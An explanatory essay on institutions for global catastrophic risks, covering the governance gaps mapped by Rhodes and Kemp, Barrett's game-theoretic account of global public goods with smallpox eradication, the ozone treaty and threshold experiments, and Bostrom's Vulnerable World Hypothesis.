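# Institutions for global catastrophic risks: central or dispersed authority, and how to empower it

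## Catastrophic risks and the institutions that deal with them now

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to a large part of humanity. The usual examples are nuclear war, a severe pandemic, extreme climate change and a supervolcanic eruption. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Not every global catastrophe would be existential, since many would leave survivors who could rebuild. Writers on the governance of these risks ask which institutions could prevent or contain such events, and whether one body or many should have the power to do so.

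The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and a volume he co-edited in 2008 brought "global catastrophic risk" to prominence, according to *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025). Scholars still disagree about how bad an event has to be to count as a global catastrophe. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) sets the threshold at the loss of 10 per cent of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) uses 15 per cent, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. Cremades (2026), co-author of a recent survey of expert opinion, puts it at roughly a quarter of humanity, about 2 billion people, or severe disruption of systems such as food and energy. Others give no number,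 such as the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, which refers only to a threat to "a large part of humanity, across multiple continents".

No event in the past hundred years reached even the lowest of these thresholds. Jehn and colleagues count COVID-19 among the recent events that came closest to a global catastrophe, and it killed well under 1 per cent of the world's people. Predictions of how institutions would cope with a global catastrophe therefore have to be based on smaller disasters and near misses.

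The definition of existential risk also varies. The US Congress limited the term to outcomes that end in human extinction in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, as Pielke notes in *Global Existential Risks* (2024). Jehn and colleagues report a wider usage that also covers catastrophes of similar magnitude, such as a long-lasting global dictatorship. The difference matters for the choice of institutions because, under the wider definition, a world authority set up to prevent an existential catastrophe could itself become one.

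Experts think few of the risks on their lists could cause human extinction. A Lancet study of October 2026 named 17 catastrophic threats to human health this century, two of them with "extinction potential", according to IFLScience's *Global Experts Identify 17 “Catastrophic” Threats To Human Health This Century* (2026). The two are nuclear war and the malicious use of AI. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) describes both as having a low likelihood.

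An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles, often with an organisation to run it, that shapes what people or states do. Its capacity is what it can get done with its information, money, staff and means of enforcement. Authority is a recognised right to decide for others. Capacity and authority often don't go together. The United Nations Environment Programme has the job of coordinating the UN's environmental treaties, but Rhodes and Kemp describe it as under-resourced and often unable to do so. A rich state with a fleet of high-altitude aircraft could perhaps cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, a form of solar geoengineering, but nobody has given any state the right to do that on behalf of the rest.

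A single institution seldom handles all of an international problem. Climate change has a framework convention, the Paris Agreement, a scientific panel, several funds, and bodies for shipping and aviation that set their own emissions goals. Political scientists call such a set of partly overlapping institutions a regime complex.

### Three questions inside one word

People who argue over "centralised" and "decentralised" governance are often answering different questions. One is about scope, or how many issues a single body covers. Another is about level, or whether decisions are made globally, by states, or by cities and provinces. The third is about how many actors can go ahead, or stop everyone else, without anyone else's consent.

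By level, the UN Security Council is about as central as any institution, because the UN Charter obliges every member state to carry out its decisions. Its scope is broad but does not ordinarily include risks such as volcanoes and asteroids. According to Rhodes and Kemp, it has a mandate over risks that arise from conflict, and under its Resolution 1540 of 2004 it also deals with the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state groups. Power within the Council is dispersed, because a substantive resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and can be vetoed by China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

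Authority over solar geoengineering is dispersed differently from authority in the Security Council. No institution explicitly controls geoengineering, so no one can veto it, and any state with the means could start. Both arrangements are decentralised, but the danger with geoengineering is that someone acts rashly, rather than the paralysis that threatens the Security Council.

Some reforms would change little because they would centralise only scope. For example, governments could put every global catastrophic risk under one UN agency but let each great power veto what the agency did.

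### Who covers which risk

The fullest survey of existing arrangements is by Rhodes and Kemp, written in 2019 for the Global Challenges Foundation, which promotes better global governance. For each of eight hazards and two underlying drivers of catastrophe, they listed the main treaties, organisations and expert networks and judged what was missing. They meant the survey to be representative, not exhaustive, and the judgements about what was missing are their own expert opinion. The table summarises their 2019 findings.

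| Hazard or driver | Arrangements in place | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Many treaties on arms, testing and proliferation; inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency | Arsenals still large enough for a nuclear winter; very little preparation for the aftermath |
| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | World Health Organization (WHO) and its animal and plant counterparts; two weapons conventions | No verification of the ban on biological weapons; weak national capacity to contain outbreaks |
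| Climate change | UN framework convention, Paris Agreement, scientific panel, large funds | Weak compliance; no plan for tipping points; no limits on fossil fuel extraction |
| Asteroid impact | Detection, warning and work on deflection, through UN space bodies and national agencies | Preparation for an actual impact |
| Solar geoengineering | A non-binding decision of 2010 under the biodiversity convention; a ban on military weather modification | Binding rules on civilian research or deployment |
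| Super-volcanic eruption | Networks of observatories and researchers | No organisation with a mandate; no standard alert levels; little preparedness |
| AI | Voluntary safety work by companies and experts; stalled talks on autonomous weapons | International law on highly capable AI and on cyberwarfare |
| Unknown risks | Scattered foresight exercises | Any established system for spotting new threats |
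| Ecological collapse (driver) | Effective ozone treaties; weaker ones on biodiversity and chemicals | Nitrogen, phosphorus, fresh water, airborne particles |
| Inequality (driver) | Exchange of tax information; equity clauses in many treaties | Any direct governance |

A risk can be covered by many institutions and remain dangerous. Climate change has more institutions than almost any other risk in the table, yet the projections that Rhodes and Kemp cite still put median warming at between 2.6 and 3.5 °C by 2100. Biological weapons are covered by a convention with near-universal moral backing, but its support unit had only three people at the time of the survey.

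Attention does not follow the size of the danger either. Rhodes and Kemp put super-volcanic eruptions at about one in 17,000 years and globally catastrophic asteroid impacts at one in several hundred thousand, yet asteroid risk is much better governed. This must be partly because engineers can hope to deflect an asteroid, while nobody can stop an eruption. (The survey is not quite consistent here. The abstract of the original report, Kemp and Rhodes's *The cartography of global catastrophic governance* (2020), puts asteroids among the hazards with more gaps than effective policy, although the detailed entry rates the coverage of detection and prevention as good.) Habit and history also matter. Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?* describes a 2020 study for which Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson searched the UN's digital library. Nuclear war accounted for 69 per cent of explicit mentions of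 existential risk, while AI, synthetic biology and supervolcanoes barely appeared or were absent.

The table shows a recurring gap in arrangements for responding after a catastrophe. Rhodes and Kemp found that the response to nuclear war, asteroids, volcanoes and unknown risks would depend on the world's general system for disaster relief. That system consists mainly of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the Sendai Framework, a non-binding plan for 2015 to 2030. Both concentrate on natural disasters well below the catastrophic scale, and neither was designed for the worst cases that the specialised regimes leave to them.

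Rhodes and Kemp concluded that governance is fragmented both within and between hazards, and that no central body has the power to coordinate responses to global catastrophic risks or to foresee them. They recommended instruments that address several risks at once, stronger foresight at the UN, and work on "tail risk treaties", under which states would quickly step up action once early warning signs appeared. They also saw a use for a UN-wide coordinating body if action on one risk could make another worse, but they did not argue for a world authority. Boyd and Wilson similarly wanted a dedicated UN body for each major threat and another to coordinate them. These proposals concern the range of risks that institutions cover, and a coordinating body can notice a gap, such as a lack of volcano monitoring, without having any power to command states.

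*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports that scepticism about current arrangements was also widespread among people inside the system. It draws on interviews with 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology, including civil servants from the UK government, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission. In early 2020 a UN policy lead on health security said of pandemics, "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Several interviewees thought that governance improves only after a disaster of some size. Sixteen people found through personal contacts cannot represent all policymakers. But if they are right, waiting for a disaster is a poor way to improve governance of the largest risks, because a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity may leave few institutions able to learn from it.

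Some entries in the survey are out of date. The treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons came into force in 2021, without any nuclear-armed states, and New START, the last treaty limiting the strategic arsenals of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025. The overall picture has changed less. The World Academy of Art and Science, summarising the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report, notes that there are coordinated responses to the threat of asteroids but nothing comparable for tipping points in the Earth system. The report's *Conclusion* makes the same criticism of fragmentation as Rhodes and Kemp, with "one agency for forests, another for oceans, a third for emissions", and calls the world's collective capacity to reduce these risks "weak at best". The foundation exists to argue for more global governance, so this view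 is to be expected. The World Economic Forum is a quite different organisation, but its *Global Risks Report 2026* also describes multilateral cooperation as facing growing obstacles.

### Too little power and too much

In November 2026 the journal *One Earth* published a horizon scan of global catastrophic risks, led by Giuseppe Dal Prá of the Odyssean Institute and the Cambridge ecologist William Sutherland. A horizon scan is a structured way of asking experts what others are overlooking. According to Existential Crunch, whose author took part, 32 scientists submitted issues they thought were neglected, which produced 96 candidates, and then cut these to the 15 that most of them judged most important. They did this work in 2024, two years before publication.

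The integration of AI into nuclear weapons systems came first. "State capacity deficits" came second, ahead of cascading failures in the global food system. The participants used the term for governments with growing debts, falling public trust and less political stability, which can no longer provide essential services or respond properly to a catastrophe. "Supercharged surveillance states" came seventh. These states combine facial recognition, biometric data and social media monitoring to gain a degree of social control that societies may be unable to undo.

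The group was looking for emerging or neglected contributors to catastrophe, so nuclear war and pandemics do not appear as separate items. The second-place rank for weak states reflects how much a few dozen specialists thought others were underrating the issue, not how many people it will kill. Still, they placed both too little state power and too much of it among the top seven. Cremades observes that nearly all 15 issues involve institutions and depend on whether states and international bodies have the capacity and legitimacy to respond.

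The obvious remedy for the second item on the list is to give governments more money, information and means of enforcement, but some of those means make up the seventh item. For example, a government that can trace every contact of an infected traveller can do the same to a dissident. The participants worried that surveillance would reduce citizens' freedom, and they also expected it to leave citizens with less agency and less able to respond to extraordinary crises. If they are right, a state can become worse at handling a catastrophe even as it gains much more control over its people.

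## Which risks need every state to cooperate

A state with the money and staff to reduce a catastrophic risk may choose not to, because most of the benefit would go to other states. Economists call such protection a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else. National defence is the standard example. People who pay nothing benefit as much as those who pay, so everyone is tempted to free-ride by leaving the cost to others.

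Governments overcome this problem at home with taxes and, in some countries, conscription. No institution can tax states. The UN charges its members dues, but states join it by choice. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett concludes that arrangements between states therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each state must find it in its own interest to do its part.

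Suppose that ten states can each pay 1 to reduce a shared risk, and that each payment brings a benefit of 0.3 to every state. One payment produces 3 in total, but the state that pays gets back only 0.3, so it is 0.7 better off not paying, whatever the others do. If all ten pay, each has a net gain of 2. If they all follow their own interest, nobody pays and each gets 0. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. It arises whenever a contribution costs more than it returns to the contributor but less than it returns to the whole group.

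Two states can often escape the dilemma by threatening to retaliate. If each payment brings 0.6 to each of two states, a state that keeps paying after its partner stops loses 0.4, so its threat to stop as well is believable. The same threat is weak among ten states, because when one stops, the other nine still gain 1.7 each by continuing to pay, and they would lose that gain if they punished the free-rider by stopping too. Barrett's example is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. Other countries went ahead with it after the United States declined to ratify it.

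### How contributions combine

In the ten-state example the contributions add up, but for many risks they combine in some other way, which changes how many states have to take part. Barrett sorted global public goods by how their supply depends on what states do, in a table that AI Impacts (2016) reproduces. Four of his types matter most for catastrophic risks. In the formulas below, G is the protection everyone gets and xᵢ is state i's contribution. For mutual restraint, aᵢ is 1 if state i does the dangerous thing and 0 if it refrains.

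| Type | Formula | Example | What institutions have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best effort | G = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Asteroid impact | Find one able state, or a few to share the cost |
| Weakest link | G = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Eradicating a deadly disease | Help or persuade the states that do least |
| Total effort | G = x₁ + … + xₙ | Climate change | Get the large contributors to do more than suits them individually |
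| Mutual restraint | G = 1 − max(a₁, …, aₙ) | Nuclear war | Keep every capable state from acting |

A best-effort task will probably get done if the most interested state would gain more than the whole task costs. Barrett argued in a commentary for Resources that this would be true of deflecting an asteroid known to be approaching. If no state would gain that much alone, several can share the cost, as European states did to build the particle physics laboratory CERN. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, was less confident, because leaders of several able states may each prefer that another state pays. Even so, those states only have to agree on who pays, and they don't need the consent of 190 governments.

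Barrett also lists solar geoengineering among best-effort goods, but one state could supply more cooling than others want, and preventing that takes mutual restraint.

Weakest-link tasks and mutual restraint can both fail because of a single state, but usually for different reasons. A poor state may want to stamp out a disease but lack the means. Any state can refrain from using nuclear weapons, but restraint may mean giving up an advantage, and AI Impacts notes that many countries have strong incentives to keep a nuclear deterrent. Outside money can pay for a vaccination campaign, but it is much less likely to persuade a government to give up a weapon that it thinks keeps it safe. But fewer states have to be persuaded, since only those with the weapon can use it.

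Limiting climate change requires more than a handful of states to cooperate, but not every state. Anomaly points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter. When Barrett wrote for Resources, just after the 2007 Bali climate conference, the two largest emitters each accounted for no more than a quarter of the problem. He also warned that if only a few countries cut their emissions, industries that burn a lot of fuel would move to the others.

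The same risk can involve several of these structures. Barrett's table lists suppressing an outbreak at its source as a best-effort task and preventing new diseases from emerging as a weakest-link task. Developing a vaccine takes only one successful laboratory. Asking whether pandemics need a global authority can be misleading, because some of the work requires every state while one state can do other parts alone.

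### Smallpox

Smallpox killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in 1967, the year WHO began an intensified campaign to eradicate it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia ten years later. Eradication is one of the clearest examples of a weakest-link good, because the disease could spread again from any country that still had it.

Rich countries had already eliminated smallpox at home, but they kept vaccinating in case travellers brought it back. The vaccine killed a small number of people every year. In the United States, vaccination, its side effects and checks on international traffic cost about $150 million in 1968, according to Miller, Barrett and Henderson in *Control and Eradication*. (Henderson had directed the WHO campaign.) Eradication would end these costs permanently, and it would save a great many lives in poor countries.

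International donors gave about $98 million to the campaign to eradicate smallpox, and the countries where the disease was still endemic spent about $200 million. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett put the benefits to the world at $1.35 billion a year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a permanent benefit of that size has a present value of $45 billion (1.35 ÷ 0.03), which is 459 times the donors' $98 million. This ratio leaves out the endemic countries' $200 million, on the assumption that only the donors' money was an extra cost of eradicating smallpox rather than controlling it. Miller and colleagues, using slightly higher benefits, got a ratio of 483 to 1 without the endemic countries' spending and 159 to 1 with it. Either figure would make smallpox eradication one of the best investments governments have ever made.

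Smallpox eradication still came close to failing. The Soviet Union proposed it in 1958, and WHO's member states agreed unanimously the next year but provided little money. The resolution behind the 1967 campaign had a budget of only $2.4 million a year, and it passed by a very narrow margin. Compulsory dues covered about a third of the international funding. The rest depended on voluntary gifts, which came in slowly and in small amounts even when the Horn of Africa was the last place with smallpox.

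Free riding should not have been much of a threat to smallpox eradication. Once every other country has eliminated the disease, the last one has a strong reason to do the same, because it can then stop vaccinating too. Donors also had good selfish reasons to pay. The Center for Global Development reports that the United States recovers its entire contribution every 26 days. Yet Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, concluded that success was not inevitable, contrary to what theory suggests. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* draws two explanations from his paper, that each rich country expected another to pay and that no domestic lobby pressed governments to spend the money. Barrett's earlier chapter suggests a simpler explanation, that governments didn't understand how much they stood to save.

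Luck also played a part. The task force's preface says that eradication may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war, in which WHO had no power to intervene. Somalia had a working government in 1977 but not after 1991. Barrett later doubted that the world could repeat the achievement.

In 2004, 16 years and more than $3 billion into the campaign against polio, local leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano refused to take part in a national immunisation day because they believed the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and sterility drugs. Polio then spread to nine countries that had been free of it, as Miller and colleagues recount, and health workers had to run special vaccination programmes in areas with more than 300 million people. WHO eventually persuaded the leaders to cooperate.

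An authority able to tax states would have solved the smallpox campaign's funding problem. It is much less clear that an authority able to coerce them would have helped in Kano, where people already suspected outsiders of poisoning them. For some other diseases, the last country with cases may have no selfish reason to eliminate them, because it would bear the whole cost of doing so and get only a fraction of the world's benefit. For this reason, Barrett argued in *Global Disease Eradication* that eradication will in general require strong international institutions, even though smallpox should have needed only coordination.

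### Trade and the ozone layer

The ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation, is a total-effort good. In the 1980s the main threat to it was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in aerosols. The United States had good reason to act alone. In a 1988 analysis cited by Barrett, its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that halving American emissions would bring Americans benefits worth 65 times the cost, even if no other country did anything. But acting alone would mostly have delayed the damage. The agency projected that half of the ozone would be gone by 2100 without controls, and 49 per cent if only the United States made cuts. It needed other countries to act too, but they had an incentive to free-ride.

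The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by 1999. It also restricted trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, between members and non-members. It would come into force only when at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986 had ratified it.

The ten-state example shows why these last two rules mattered. Suppose that members stop some of their trade with non-members, and that each state loses 0.2 for every partner affected. A state that joins still gives up 0.7 by paying its contribution, and it also loses some trade with every state outside the treaty. A state that stays out loses some trade with every member. When six of the other nine have joined, a state loses 1.3 by joining (0.7 plus 0.6 for three partners) and 1.2 by staying out. When seven have joined, it loses 1.1 by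 joining and 1.4 by staying out. From then on, a state is better off joining, and the loss from staying out grows with each new member.

There are now two stable outcomes, one where all ten states join the treaty and one where none do, and all ten prefer the first. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. Each state is willing to do its part as long as it trusts enough others to do theirs, so nobody has to force it. Requiring a minimum number of ratifications provided that trust, since no country would be bound until enough others were too. In the example, if a treaty started with eight members, they would stay because each would have seven partners.

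To work, a trade threat has to be believable and painful. Barrett argues that the ozone treaty's threat was believable because members had their own reasons to restrict trade, since CFC production could otherwise have moved to non-members and undone the members' cuts. It was painful because treaty members made up most of the world's market. Trade restrictions under the Atlantic tuna treaty have had little effect, because the treaty had only about 35 members when Barrett wrote and countries that ignored its quotas could sell their fish elsewhere.

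Poorer countries had less to gain from protecting the ozone layer, so in 1990 the members of the ozone treaty agreed that rich members would pay the extra costs that developing countries incurred by complying. These contributions were compulsory, whereas most of the outside money for eradicating smallpox was given voluntarily. By 2006 the ozone fund had raised $1.6 billion with no serious trouble over non-payment.

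It is hard to say how much of the treaty's success came from the trade rules. Anomaly objects that CFCs had fairly cheap and effective substitutes, and fossil fuels did not. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that scientists agreed on the cause, that the public could easily grasp the risk of skin cancer, and that most countries expected to gain more than they paid. Barrett accepts that the benefits were very large relative to the costs. He replies that countries still took part and complied after members tightened the treaty to cover almost 100 chemicals, which raised the cost of each further cut. That counts in favour of the trade rules, but it doesn't separate their effect from the effect of good substitutes.

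Climate treaties have mostly lacked such rules. The Kyoto Protocol gave Canada, a member, no incentive to comply, and Canada's emissions were more than 30 per cent above its limit when Barrett wrote for Resources. The economist William Nordhaus has suggested that members of a climate agreement give one another trade benefits that outsiders don't get, an idea that *Earth stewardship* compares to the ozone treaty. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) found that linking trade to a public good creates, at best, a coordination game. Such an agreement could therefore still fail if too few countries joined at the start. Trade restrictions would also cost members far more than they did for ozone, because fossil fuels go into making almost everything.

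Technical standards can sometimes have the same effect. For decades governments tried to limit the oil that tankers released when they flushed their tanks at sea, but they had no good way of checking. In the 1970s they agreed instead on a treaty that required separate tanks for ballast water. Ports could easily see whether a ship had them and turn it away if it didn't. As more ports did so, tankers without separate tanks became less useful to their owners, and by 2003 the countries in the treaty had almost 97 per cent of the world's shipping tonnage.

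### When the danger line is known

The threat of catastrophe could in principle push governments to cut emissions, as trade restrictions pushed them to protect the ozone layer. If governments knew exactly how much pollution would set off a catastrophe, each would know that its own failure to cut emissions could bring disaster on itself as well as everyone else.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this idea on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg. They put the students in groups of ten and gave each player €11 to spend on chips for a common pool. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Each chip in the pool paid €0.05 to every member of the group, but if the pool held fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Each player also had €20 that could not be spent on chips, so that nobody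 would leave in debt. The players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. Then they bought their chips simultaneously.

A group could reach the threshold of 150 chips if each player bought 15, at a cost of €6 per player. A player who then backed out would save €6 but lose €15.75, so each player was better off contributing if the others did. In two of the four treatments, however, the players knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200. Within that range, buying another of the expensive chips cost €1 and cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction was worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also received the usual €0.05, for a total return of €0.20. Uncertainty had therefore turned a coordination problem back into a prisoners' dilemma, because the chip was worth €2 to the group but no purely selfish player would buy it.

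In a second paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range in steps, using 500 students in five treatments. In both papers, each treatment had ten groups of ten students.

| Paper | Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Groups that avoided catastrophe for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 |
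| 2012 | 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 |
| 2012 | 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| 2012 | 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 |
| 2014 | 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 |
| 2014 | 145–155 | €15 | 4 of 10 |
| 2014 | 140–160 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| 2014 | 135–165 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| 2014 | 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 |

(The 2014 results for the known threshold and the widest range match the 2012 ones so closely that the two papers may share those groups.)

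In the 2012 experiment, uncertainty about the threshold for catastrophe sharply reduced cooperation, but uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not. Groups that knew the threshold contributed over 150 chips on average, and those that didn't contributed fewer than 80. Almost everyone who knew the threshold kept their pledge, but at least three-quarters of the others broke theirs.

The theory also predicted roughly where cooperation would break down. An expensive chip is worth buying only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than the loss divided by the chip's net cost. That limit is 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips, which falls between the two ranges of 10 and 20. With the range of 10, four groups contributed enough to guarantee success, and the other six each had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. With the range of 20, every group failed.

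Other experiments had broadly similar results. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015) found that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and that groups did especially badly under ambiguity, when they did not know how likely each possible threshold was. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play in groups of six over ten rounds, so that they could see what others had paid and respond. Halfway through, some groups received an early warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds. Narrowing the range to within 10 per cent of the expected value improved cooperation, though not reliably, while narrowing it to within 30 per cent was not precise enough to do so.

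### Students and states

The success rates in these experiments are not reliable forecasts for governments. The students were anonymous equals, and in the Magdeburg experiments they played for real only once, faced a penalty of at most €20, and knew the results by the end of the session. The Magdeburg instructions also used neutral language that did not mention climate change, to avoid biasing the students. States differ in wealth and in how much they would suffer, and the worst effects of climate change may fall on people not yet born. Governments also answer to voters and industries.

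Some of these differences should make states better at cooperating. Diplomats meet face to face for years and can write treaties with penalties, which the students couldn't do. Other differences could make states worse at it. In theory, selfish players would contribute nothing when they did not know the threshold, but many students gave their ten cheap chips anyway. Finance ministries might not be so generous.

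The comparison between treatments is more useful than the rates. Students from the same university played under the same rules, and changing what they knew about the threshold was enough to make cooperation collapse. This is good evidence that an uncertain threshold weakens the incentive to act, but weaker evidence that states would cooperate if the threshold were clear. Barrett and Dannenberg thought in 2012 that countries "very likely" would. But governments almost let the smallpox eradication campaign fail for lack of a few million dollars a year, even though its target of zero cases was about as clear as any global problem could have, and success would benefit everyone enormously.

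In any case, clear thresholds are rare. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets have a critical threshold between 350 and 550 parts per million of atmospheric carbon dioxide. That range is much too wide to get anyone to cooperate the way the students did when they knew the threshold.

### How much central authority each kind of risk needs

The case for central authority is weakest for best-effort tasks, since one capable state or a small group can do the work, and a central body would mainly help to share the cost. Weakest-link tasks do require every state to take part, but the main need is for a body with a reliable income that can help the poorest states. Compulsory dues would have helped the smallpox campaign more than a power to give orders. For total-effort problems such as climate change, states need a way to make free riding unprofitable. A world authority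 could do this by force, but the ozone treaty did so without one, under unusually favourable conditions.

The need for mutual restraint is the best argument for a body that can inspect states and stop them from breaking their promises. A country that breaks its promise on emissions adds a little to a large total, and other countries have time to put pressure on it. But if a state breaks a promise not to use nuclear weapons, the violation may itself be the catastrophe, and trade sanctions afterwards would do little. The argument becomes stronger as more actors become able to cause such damage.

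## The argument that dangerous technology calls for central power

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and few others could easily build them, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. This physical requirement limits the number of governments that have to restrain one another. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would happen if some later invention were as destructive as a nuclear weapon but far easier to make. He argues that civilisation might then survive only if governments had much more power over their citizens, or if some global authority had much more power over governments.

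Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (harmful, or a mixture). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

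### Easy nukes

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines that Szilard also realised that anyone could set one off with a piece of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard wants to keep this secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If he convinces the US government to close every physics department, the dismissed physicists try to guess the reason, someone who thinks the ban is mistaken publishes the answer, and scientists abroad discover it themselves.

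The government could try to remove the materials instead. It could seize batteries, but broken glass would remain in the landscape for years. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In his optimistic scenario, the survivors would live with paid informants, police raids on their homes and execution on the spot for possessing banned materials. In his pessimistic one, society would break down until nobody could build a bomb any more.

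Nobody in 1933 could have known that nuclear weapons would turn out to be hard to make. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, so the energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. He also notes that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

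### The hypothesis and its premises

Bostrom argues that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization" extremely likely, unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a comparable economic collapse. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share.

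Bostrom calls the present world order the semi-anarchic default condition, and it has three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to commit a crime, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population condemns. Second, the capacity for global governance is limited, because there is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Third, people's motives vary. Most want things like money and status, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

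The hypothesis combines a claim about nature (there is a black ball in the urn) with a claim about politics (the world as now organised would not survive drawing it). Bostrom calls its truth an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation is not necessarily doomed, because people could change any of the conditions it depends on, by stopping technological development, altering human motives, or building up policing and global governance.

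He has little hope for the first two. Halting all invention would mean permanent stagnation, which he counts as an existential catastrophe itself. It makes more sense to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, an approach called differential technological development. But that mostly delays the danger, and it does not protect against a weapon that stays easier to build than any defence.

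Changing the motives of people who want destruction would reduce the risk surprisingly little. Bostrom calls these people the apocalyptic residual and finds it plausible that they make up more than one in a million of the population. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. Halving that to 4,000 would cut the risk by much less than half, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with a technology that doesn't exist yet. Bostrom treats each order of magnitude for the number needed as roughly equally likely. On that assumption, the risk rises with the logarithm of the number of people, N, and halving N reduces it by log 2 ÷ log N. For 8,000 people, the reduction is about 8 per cent, within the 5 to 10 per cent range he suggests.

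### Four kinds of vulnerability

Which power civilisation would need depends on who does the damage. Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability and names each after an imaginary example.

| Type | Who causes the devastation | Would preventive policing help? | Would global governance help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "easy nukes" | A few individuals or small groups who want it | Yes, in every state | Yes, if some states refuse to police |
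| 2a, "safe first strike" | A few powerful states with a reason to attack | Hardly, and it may do harm | Yes |
| 2b, "worse global warming" | A great many people, each adding a little | Ordinary enforcement is usually enough | Yes, if some states would free-ride |
| 0, "surprising strangelets" | Well-meaning people who misjudge a risk | No | No, unless someone notices the danger |

Type 1 covers technologies that are easy to use, very destructive, or some combination of the two. Most cities would survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, but if they could spend that year making a germ that would kill billions after a single release, one success anywhere would be enough to cause that catastrophe. Threats of punishment don't work on people who are willing to die, so the police have to stop them beforehand. This makes protection a weakest-link good, like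 the eradication of smallpox, though here the weakest link might be a rich democracy. Bostrom accepts that, in such a world, a state that refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy would endanger everyone else, much like a failed state that shelters pirates. Other states would need some means of making it comply.

In Type 2a, powerful actors gain by doing something terrible. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because neither could find all of the other's submarines, so striking first would have achieved little. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first would have survived more or less intact, and each side might have attacked for fear that the other would. Better policing at home would not have helped, and Bostrom thinks it could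 make matters worse, since it strengthens states that still have no reliable way to settle their disputes. A global authority could order all nuclear weapons dismantled and send in inspectors, or keep its own arsenal in case anyone cheated.

Type 2b is a total-effort problem that has become deadly. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that emissions would bring 15 or 20 °C of warming instead of the roughly 3 °C actually forecast. He guesses that saving less than 1 per cent of income might be enough to tempt half of humanity into such a harmful act. Governments would not need universal surveillance, because emissions take decades to build up and polluters can be fined afterwards. They would need a way to stop other governments from free-riding.

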